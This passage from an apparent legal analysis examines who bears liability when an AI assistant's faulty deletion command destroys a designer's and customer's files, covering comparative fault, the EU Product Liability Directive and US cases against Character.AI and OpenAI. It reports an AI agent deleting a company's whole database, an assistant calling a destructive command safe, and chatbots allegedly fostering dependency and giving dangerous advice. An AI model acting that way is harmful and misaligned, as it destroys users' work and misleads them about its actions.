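Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* took Railway's account as an apparent admission of some fault. The repair itself would prove little in an American court, because the rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using a later improvement to show earlier carelessness. The dashboard would be better evidence, because Railway had already built the 48-hour delay there. It extended the delay to the other route within days, which suggests that B, the burden of taking the precaution, was small.

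Railway could reply that its API did what the company had always promised, and that customers' automated scripts relied on that behavior. It could also blame the customer for leaving such a powerful token on a computer. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

No person ran the PocketOS deletion, a point Abdelwahab emphasizes. "A human running a CLI command knows why they're running it," he writes, referring to a command typed in a terminal. The designer also knew why they were running their command, but they were wrong about what it would do. An undo function protects against that mistake whether a person or an agent makes it.

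Forty-eight hours might not have been enough, because the designer could have missed the loss for longer. An undo function also covers only the kind of deletion its makers had in mind. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command inside a database had destroyed its contents, and cited the PocketOS recovery. A reply explained that the same safeguards did not apply and that Railway could do nothing without backups.

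The terminal has no delay of this kind, but the assistant could have created one by moving the files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The missing quotation marks would then have misplaced the client's work, and the designer could have moved it back. However, this approach frees no disk space until the user empties the holding folder.

### Dividing the 12,000

Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault to the designer and 40% to the provider. The designer knew what the disk held, had no usable backup and started the deletion without looking. The provider's model wrote the faulty line even though it had received a name that showed what the line needed, and then called the result safe. Another court could reasonably reverse the shares.

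Yao offers one way to argue about the percentages. A person who acts on specialist advice has a duty to question it, and bears part of the fault for following advice that is clearly unreasonable. Fault shifts back to the adviser if the adviser hid the advice's uncertainty, which may also amount to negligent misrepresentation. The assistant told the designer, without expressing any doubt, that the command cleared temporary files, which counts against the provider.

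Yao separates people who set a goal and let the AI carry it out from people who carry out what the AI recommends. The designer, however, does not fit neatly into either group, having set the goal and then carried out the method the assistant chose. Yao's emphasis on the log of the interaction is more useful here, because the saved chat would show the space in the folder's name, the faulty line and the lack of any warning.

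Under pure comparative fault, which California and New York follow, the designer's compensation falls by the designer's share of the blame, so the designer recovers 40% of 8,000, or 3,200. Many other states, including Texas, bar claimants who are mostly at fault, so the designer would get nothing there. If the designer were only 49% at fault, the designer would recover 4,080 under either rule. Maryland and a few other places keep an older, harsher rule that generally defeats a negligence claim if any carelessness by the claimant contributed to the loss.

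The customer did nothing wrong, so the customer can claim the full 4,000. Under joint liability, the customer can collect all of it from either the designer or the provider, and whoever pays can then seek the other's share. Under separate liability, the designer owes 2,400 and the provider 1,600. If the designer had no money, the provider would pay the full 4,000 under joint liability, but the customer would receive only 1,600 under separate liability. California keeps joint liability for financial losses like this one.

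If both can pay, the whole loss ends up as follows.

| Rule for the designer's own claim | Designer recovers | Designer bears in the end | Provider bears in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure comparative fault | 3,200 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| No recovery for a claimant mostly at fault | 0 | 10,400 | 1,600 |

Under the second rule, the designer bears about 87% of the loss for 60% of the fault.

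### When the user is an employee

If an employee runs the command at work, the employer is usually liable for the harm to others, even if the employer itself was careful. This doctrine, called respondeat superior, covers wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. In the example, the customer could claim the designer's share from the employer, or the full 4,000 under joint liability. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance.

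An employee can act within the scope of their job even when doing something the employer has not approved. Someone who uses a forbidden chatbot to clear space on a work server is still doing the employer's work. Courts call a small departure from the job a detour, and call it a frolic when the employee abandons the job for their own purposes. Someone who wipes an office drive while tidying a personal photo collection may be on a frolic, in which case the employer might not be vicariously liable.

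The employer might still be liable for its own carelessness. It may have kept no backups, given a junior employee permission to delete shared folders, or encouraged staff to use AI tools without teaching them to check before deleting. If the employer sues the provider over its own lost files, a court will normally count the employee's carelessness against the employer. If the employee's share of the fault is again 60% and the lost work is worth 6,000, the employer would recover 2,400 under pure comparative fault.

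Unlike an employer, the customer who hired the freelance designer is generally not liable for the designer's carelessness, because people who hire independent contractors specify the result and leave the method to the contractor.

Whoever uses an AI assistant is not vicariously liable for its mistakes as an employer is for an employee's, because this kind of liability requires a wrong by somebody who can owe a duty, and the assistant cannot. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose tracing an AI system's behaviour to the choices of the people who built, deployed and used it. A negligence claim over the designer's command would have to do roughly the same anyway.

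### How mock jurors judge people who follow AI advice

The 60% in the example is a guess, and no published experiment seems to have tested how jurors divide fault over a pasted command. Several have tested how people judge doctors who followed or rejected an AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times larger, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

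In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher averages mean participants found the doctor more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
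| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Accepting standard advice was the safest choice in every sample. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard treatment did not clearly protect the doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts where American courts use juries. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31).

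Radiologists are also more likely to be blamed when they disagree with an AI that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when the AI also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it.

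These results are mildly encouraging for the designer, who took the assistant's advice and used an ordinary way of deleting a folder. But the designer relied on a general chatbot, while the doctors in the dosage stories used a tool their hospital had adopted. Participants also judged only the doctor, not the company that made the AI, so their leniency towards a doctor who followed the advice doesn't show that they would have made the company pay instead.

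In the brain-bleed experiment, some participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, a third of these participants sided with the patient, compared with half of those who hadn't seen the error rate. In this experiment, the error rate helped the radiologist who had agreed with the AI, although a provider might expect that publishing its assistant's error rate would lead jurors to blame users for relying on it.

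Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which an AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% did so when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, though the patient suffered the same injury. Jurors might likewise go easier on a designer who had listed the folder's contents before deleting them, even if the designer had misread the list.

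### Criminal responsibility

Criminal liability depends far more on what the user knew. Suppose the command wipes a stranger's server. A user who honestly believed it would clear their own temporary files lacks the guilty mind that most serious offences require. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses people whom an AI agent hires for work that turns out to be part of a crime, and compares them to the "innocent agents" of older cases. In one, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife. When a deletion is accidental, there may be nobody like the husband to convict, because the assistant cannot commit a crime and the provider intended no harm. The server's owner is then left with a civil claim. A user who knows the command will wipe the server and runs it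 without any right to do so is as guilty as if they had written it. A user might also suspect what the command will do and avoid asking. Krook notes that such wilful ignorance may be enough for a conviction.

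## Product liability in the European Union

Under strict liability, the designer would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the provider was careless. Strict liability for products in the European Union rests mainly on a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a version from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It makes a claim much easier to prove, but it covers at most 2,000 of the designer's 12,000.

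### Which assistants the new rules cover

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, so none was late on 5 December. If a state misses the deadline, the designer cannot rely on the directive alone to sue the provider, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the designer might have a claim against the state for the delay.

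The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern products that reached it before that date, even if the accident happens later. (Read literally, neither set of rules covers a product released on 9 December itself.) So a designer who loses files in 2028 because of an assistant released in 2025 may have to rely on the old rules, which define a product as a movable thing or electricity.

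Lawyers debated whether standalone software was a product under the 1985 directive, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*. Mantrov (2023) argues in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* that it was not. The new directive introduces compensation for lost private data, as Wagner (2024) notes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*.

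An assistant that is substantially modified counts as a new product from the day the manufacturer makes the change, even if the change arrives as a software update. Unless specific safety rules define the term, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A provider that switches to a safer model could therefore argue that the old rules still apply, though the designer would answer that changing the model creates a new product.

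The EU's product liability rules cover a free assistant if a company supplies it commercially, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person harmed can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. When one company builds a coding tool around another's defective model, each can be liable for the whole loss.

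### Information or defective software

Numbered explanations called recitals precede the directive's binding articles. Under Recital 13, software is a product however it is supplied, including over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the recital excludes the content of digital files, such as media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". The assistant is an AI system, but it gave the designer a line of text, which may count as information.

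The provider will argue that the recommended command is information rather than a product, because a shell command is source code that a person can read and change before running it. Recital 16 partly supports this argument. It makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as the design a 3D printer uses to make an object, but the legislators made no similar exception for scripts. A deletion command also controls a machine, but it produces no object.

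The designer could reply that the word "mere" matters. Many programs must be translated into machine instructions before they can run, so their source code differs from the working software. A shell runs the text of a command as written, and doing so deleted the designer's files. Still, a court may be reluctant to call one line in a chat a product, and the designer's claim does not depend on the court doing so.

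The designer's better argument is that the assistant is the product and the faulty command is evidence of its defect. A chat assistant mostly produces text, so if all harmful text were excluded as information, including AI systems in the directive would do very little for their users. The exclusion of information also appears only in the recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, while Article 4 lists software as a product.

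The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) supports this argument. The institute, an independent association that drafts proposals for European law, notes that services as such fall outside the directive. It compares selling someone a car, which is supplying a product, with driving them in a taxi, which is a service. For software, it distinguishes the two by asking who chose the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the input, and who mainly checks the output.

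In the example, the answer each time is the designer. This is awkward for the provider. In a negligence case, it would stress that the designer was in charge and should have checked the command, but under the institute's test those same facts make the assistant a product.

The institute considers chatbots that turn a user's input into a requested output to be products. In one of its examples, someone installs firmware (a device's built-in software) written by an AI, and the firmware damages the hardware. This is close to the designer's case, in which a person also puts the AI's code on the machine. The institute offers its test tentatively because only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle the question.

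If the Court decided that the assistant was a service, the designer could still try to sue the provider as the manufacturer of the model behind it. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court applied the old directive to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own transplant service. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that in another case, where a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery, the hospital was only a service provider because it had bought the mattress from a supplier. The argument would therefore work only against a company that developed its own model or had someone develop it. The European Law Institute also doubts whether *Veedfald* extends to software closely interwoven with a service.

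Most of this difficulty disappears when an agent runs the deletion itself, because the agent has then done more than supply information. Recital 13 would therefore help its provider much less.

### The Krone ruling

The provider's best precedent is a case about incorrect health advice in a newspaper. In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper recommended leaving a grated horseradish poultice on the skin for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader left the poultice on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher under the 1985 directive, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

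The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that a printed newspaper containing inaccurate health advice is not a defective product. The Court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. Because the advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, it was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The Court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault.

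The designer's case closely resembles this one. In both, the reader did not notice one small error in the instructions and did the harm by following them. A provider could add that its advice, too, concerned something other than its own product, namely the designer's disk.

The newspaper case differs from an assistant recommending a command in two ways. The health tip came from a member of a religious order who wrote a daily column, and the newspaper's paper and ink had no defect. Mantrov gives ink that irritates the skin as an example of a defect that would have counted. The assistant composed the command itself, and composing text is its function. The 1985 directive also covered only movable things, while the new one includes software.

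The European Law Institute makes the same distinction, using variations on the horseradish recipe. If a social media platform merely displays a user's post that gives the wrong time, it should have the same protection as a printed newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as manufacturer. It is also liable if people wrote all the recipes but faulty training made the AI select only those with the longest times. By this reasoning, the designer's assistant would not be protected, though an assistant that quoted a forum post word for word might be.

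Mantrov reads *Krone* as covering all printed media, whether or not the publisher controlled the text, and he expected the same result for an electronic newspaper under the draft of the new directive. That does not contradict the institute, because an electronic newspaper only displays what somebody wrote. Machnikowski, who co-wrote the institute's paper, accepts the result in *Krone* but not all of the Court's arguments in *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022). *Krone* therefore probably does not protect the provider, although the Court has yet to apply it to a chatbot.

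### When an assistant is defective

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and it concerns safety, not usefulness. A command that left the temporary files in place would be useless but not unsafe, unlike one that deleted a different folder.

A single bad command does not prove a defect. The European Law Institute points out that errors are constant and largely unavoidable in software, and that nobody is entitled to absolute safety. The provider will argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The designer would argue more narrowly that an assistant given a folder name that contains a space should write a command that deletes only that folder. This seems a modest expectation, but national courts will have to decide.

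Lawyers dispute whether courts may weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, as in Learned Hand's formula, when deciding if a product is defective, and will continue to do so until the Court of Justice rules on it. The release of a better model does not in itself show that the earlier one was defective.

Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. Under recital 31, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Pasting a command without studying it is at least as predictable, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. So a provider cannot easily argue that the assistant was meant only for people who check every line.

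A general notice that AI can make mistakes will not help the provider much. Under Recital 31, a provider cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A specific warning beside the command might still affect what the designer could expect, since a product's presentation is relevant to whether it is defective. For the same reason, the assistant's reassuring description of the command counts against the provider.

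The provider might also argue that nobody at the company wrote the line. It is unclear whether that argument would work under California's AB 316, but it is unlikely to succeed under recital 32, according to which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers also have a defence when the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but it does not help here because the problem of unquoted spaces is so well known.

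### Evidence and proof

The designer must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the designer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the saved chat would probably be enough, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The designer could then request the model's test results for folder names containing spaces, and the court could require the provider to compile them in a form that a non-specialist can understand.

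The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The provider can ask for evidence too, such as the designer's terminal history and backup records.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The designer may argue that deleting the wrong folder is equally obvious. To dispute this, the provider would have to argue that its assistant was working normally when it wrote the command.

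If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the designer only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions.

The technical side of causation is unusually easy to prove for a pasted command, since anyone can run it on a copy of the folders and see what it does. It is harder to prove that the AI's recommendation caused the harm, because a person chose to run the command. The European Law Institute calls causation a potential hurdle when software only prompts a person to make a decision that leads to harm, and national law governs much of that question. A defendant in Europe can therefore still argue that pressing Enter was an intervening cause.

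Article 10 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive weakens the argument that the user's decision to run the command, rather than the defect, caused the damage. A court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Losing the wrong files is the typical result of missing quotation marks in a deletion command. The provider would have to explain why a user's ordinary decision to run the command as written should rebut the presumption.

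### The designer's fault, other people's fault and the contract

The designer's carelessness can reduce or eliminate the compensation. If a court again put 60% of the fault on the designer, the 2,000 for the photos would fall to 800. A court can thus find the assistant defective because the designer's inattention was foreseeable, and still reduce the compensation because of that inattention.

Suppose instead that the photos belonged to the designer's sister, who kept them on the same disk. She would be the injured person, and the designer would be a third party in her claim against the provider. Article 13 does not let a third party's contribution to the damage reduce the provider's liability, so the provider would owe her the full 2,000. It could then try to recover the designer's share under national law.

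Recital 55 gives consumer protection as the reason for the rule and uses the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. Hackers are hard to find and may have no money, so if their share were deducted from the victim's compensation, the victim would often never recover it. The rule puts that risk on the manufacturer instead. This reasoning does not extend to the victim's own carelessness, which the victim could have avoided.

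Neither contract terms nor national law can limit or exclude the provider's liability to the injured person under the directive. A clause that caps damages at the price of a subscription would therefore not affect the claim for the photos. It might affect a claim on other grounds for the lost client work, subject to the law on unfair contract terms.

### What the designer could recover

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data.

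| Loss | Amount | Position under the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovering the family photos | 2,000 | Inside, if the photos were purely private |
| The designer's client work | 6,000 | Outside, as professional data |
| The customer's loss | 4,000 | Outside, as purely financial loss |

The photos closely match an example in Recital 20, which mentions files deleted from a hard drive and the cost of recovering them. If the designer could have restored them from a backup for free, there would be no loss to compensate. The test is how the designer used the photos, so the provider could not exclude them just because they were in a folder of client work. A photo that also appeared in the designer's professional portfolio would probably not be covered, because any professional use excludes data.

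The rule for physical property is more lenient and excludes only things used exclusively for work. If a faulty command ruined a laptop that the designer used both privately and professionally, the designer could claim compensation for the laptop but not for the client files on it. Recital 22 gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for the stricter rule for data.

The customer lost money because the designer's files were gone. The directive covers financial loss only when it results from damage within its scope, and the loss of the client files is outside that scope, so the customer cannot recover the money under the directive. Data leaks are not covered either, and a command that exposed private records instead of deleting them would raise questions of data protection law.

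The directive would cover at most a sixth of the 12,000, and the designer would receive about 7% after the reduction for fault. Wagner sees no good reason to exclude commercial property, and expects national law to continue filling the gaps. In his view, the directive's underlying principle is that liability should follow control, which digital products shift from users to manufacturers. Here the provider controlled the wording of the command, while the designer controlled the disk and decided when to run the command. But control was divided in the same way for the photos and the client work, which the same line deleted.

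### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

For the remaining 10,000, the designer and the customer would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. According to Wagner, the proposal would have added rules on access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation, but no new grounds for suing. He found it hard to make an urgent case for it.

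The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

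The issue revived in autumn 2026 after incidents in which AI agents harmed outside organisations during testing. At a summit in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Several members of Parliament disagreed.

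Members of the European Parliament debated the directive's withdrawal on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and that AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. According to Stanciuc, she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

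Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. She argued that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules offered partial cover, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The split did not entirely follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

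The new product liability rules already treat AI providers as manufacturers, which weakens the phone charger comparison. The rules do not cover harm from a system that a company is still testing and has neither released nor put into service, and this is a better argument for van Sparrentak's proposal. Kokalari's reliance on the AI Act also has a gap. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate that law, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

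If the 2022 proposal were revived unchanged, the designer would probably still not get the provider's test results in a negligence claim for the 6,000 of client work. The proposal's disclosure rules covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a general chat assistant that suggests a command is not normally one of them. Reviving it would also not remove the customer's main difficulty, which is that national law may not compensate a purely financial loss at all.

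## Product liability in the United States

EU legislation defines software as a product. American product liability is mostly state law made by judges case by case, and the Restatement they often follow gives only physical examples of products, such as cars, chairs and insecticide. If the designer sued in California without trying to prove carelessness, the court would first have to decide whether an AI assistant, or the command it wrote, is a product. The closest precedents concern people who were harmed after relying on printed information.

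### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had checked against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it, and lost. In the appeal, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) wrote that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not.

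Sneed's main worry was that strict liability for authors might stop people from sharing ideas, for fear that an honest mistake could ruin them. The claimants suggested limiting strict liability to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but Sneed thought courts could not draw that line because so many ideas come with a proposed action. Earlier claimants who, like the designer, had followed written instructions had lost similar cases. They included a nursing student who tried a remedy from a textbook and people injured in an explosion while mixing a chemical from a metalsmithing book.

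The claimants did better when they compared the guide to an aeronautical chart. Jeppesen, which makes charts for pilots, had lost several cases on this point. One concerned a corporate jet that hit Johnson Hill on a snowy night in December 1972 while approaching an airport in New York State. The hill, at 2,257 feet, was the highest ground in the area, but Jeppesen's chart omitted it and showed a nearby hill of 1,991 feet. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart. The trial judge thought strict liability covered only things that are physically dangerous in themselves, such as explosives. The appeal court in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985) rejected that view and held that the chart was a product to which strict liability could apply.

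Another chart showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport that had only part of one. An off-duty airline pilot relied on it in 1975 and crashed, killing himself, his father and his six-year-old son. Judge Davis wrote the appeal decision, which upheld the verdicts against Jeppesen. He reasoned that the charts had reached the pilot "without any individual tailoring", and that a company that mass-produces them can insure against accidents and include the cost in its price. He contrasted them with architectural plans supplied under an individual arrangement, which may not be products.

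In a third case, Jeppesen blamed the aviation agency whose data it had used. The court still applied strict liability, according to the Spatial Law blog (2008). An AI provider probably couldn't avoid strict liability by blaming the forum posts from which its model learned to write commands.

Sneed accepted the chart decisions but called charts "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass, and said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. Sneed added that software might also be like a compass when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. This remark favours the designer, though Sneed made it only in passing.

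A New York decision that Sneed cites gives another reason to treat a command differently from a book. A student hurt while doing a science project from a textbook lost the case because the book was meant to be read, and reading it had not caused the injury. A shell command is meant to be run, and running this one deleted the designer's files. The command also expresses no opinion and means little to someone who does not know the shell. The assistant's assurance that the command cleared temporary files is closer to the mushroom guide, because it is a false statement in ordinary language.

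The provider's best reply is that the assistant wrote the command for one person and one folder, so the command resembles an architect's plan more than a mass-produced chart. But nobody at the company tailored the command. The provider supplied the same model to all its customers and can spread the cost of accidents among them, which was one of Davis's reasons for holding Jeppesen liable. This answer is stronger when applied to the assistant than to the single line it wrote, so the designer should argue, as in Europe, that the assistant is the product.

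### Design, warnings and misuse

Under one of California's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The claimant could argue that anyone who asks for a command to clear one folder expects it to leave other folders alone. Under the other test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the claimant produces evidence that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

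The second test resembles Learned Hand's formula, but Gates explained that the jury judges the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. A provider that tested its model thoroughly could therefore still lose. Gates also noted that Jeppesen could have added Johnson Hill easily and cheaply, and that its own manual told staff to show the highest points. A provider's internal rules for writing safe commands could likewise be used as evidence against it.

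Jeppesen also argued that a crowded chart would be dangerous. Gates considered this a legitimate concern but did not think it justified leaving the highest hill off the chart. A provider could similarly argue that warning users too often would be dangerous, but that would hardly justify leaving a warning off a deletion command.

Claimants normally point to a safer design the manufacturer could have used, which may be difficult with an AI model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The designer therefore cannot identify a faulty line of code. But a safer design could leave the model unchanged and add a small separate program to check whether the command targets two folders when the request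 named only one.

The designer could also claim that the provider failed to warn about the deletion. Realistically, the claim would be that the assistant omitted a general warning, such as advice to list the folder's contents first because the deletion might be permanent. The most useful warning would have been "this will delete /data/client", but an assistant able to write that would probably have corrected the command.

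Florida courts reject a failure-to-warn claim if the claimant did not read the warning on the product or already knew the risk. The designer knew that the command would delete something, but did not know that it would delete the wrong folder, and would not have learned this from a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

In the Johnson Hill case, the crew had apparently flown below the minimum altitude set by federal rules. Gates held that this did not necessarily defeat the claim, because a manufacturer must anticipate some misuse. A provider may call it misuse to run a command without checking it, but that is a less serious lapse than the crew's.

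The crew's conduct could still reduce the compensation. The original jury, which had no instructions on strict liability, had blamed the accident entirely on the crew, and Gates acknowledged that their negligence might still decide the case. So the designer could prove that the assistant was defective and still recover very little. But the assistant should still count as a product even though the designer pressed Enter, just as the charts did even though the pilots read them and flew the planes themselves.

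### What the Character.AI ruling decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to characters on the company's chatbot app, Character.AI. Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its app was a service and that product liability does not apply to ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

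Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, a way to report problems, and a way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. She relied partly on a Florida case that also concerned how an app worked rather than any idea it expressed. In that case, the ride-hailing company Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash.

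The ruling came before trial, when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with terms largely undisclosed. No appeal court will therefore review the decision, and other courts need not follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this one might offer claimants "false hope".

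The ruling helps the designer only if the complaint is worded to target the software's design. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat information or words as products, and a provider would say that a wrong command is wrong information. The designer could instead complain that the software did not check deletion commands or preview what they would delete. The designer could also argue that a command is not an idea, but that argument depends more on the chart cases than on this ruling.

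Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, because Garcia claimed that the underlying model was built at Google and that Google helped integrate it. A company whose model powers another firm's coding tool could face a similar claim.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In California, a much larger group of claims concerns OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), San Francisco Superior Court brought together 12 lawsuits under the reference JCCP 5431. The court found the cases complex, recommended that they be heard in San Francisco, and paused them until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, is defective or harmed anyone.

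The claimants allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because OpenAI designed it to make users psychologically dependent. They cite its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users. They also say OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but National Law Review reports that the company calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

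Courts have already disagreed about this distinction in social media cases. A California state court compared Facebook to a service because it connects people. A federal court in the same state asked whether each feature the claimants complained about resembled a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. The feature-by-feature approach fits the designer's case better, because the part of an assistant that produces shell commands works much like an ordinary software tool, even if the rest resembles a conversation.

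### A pastor's health and a university shooting

Two other lawsuits concern people who allegedly acted on ChatGPT's answers. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that he consulted the chatbot for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He then suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs.

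The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI as reportedly the first over medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The claims include negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", according to Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*. In MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, an OpenAI spokesperson responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should use it in place of medical care.

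If the pastor's account is true, he suffered a serious physical injury, which courts readily compensate, but the advice he followed was information in ordinary language, like the advice in the mushroom guide. The designer can more easily argue that the assistant was a tool, but lost only files and money. OpenAI's reply would also be weaker against the designer. A company can say that its chatbot is no substitute for a doctor, but many people use assistants to write commands, and providers sell them for that purpose.

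The second lawsuit follows a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker's delusions and supplied information about weapons and when the campus would be busiest. Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

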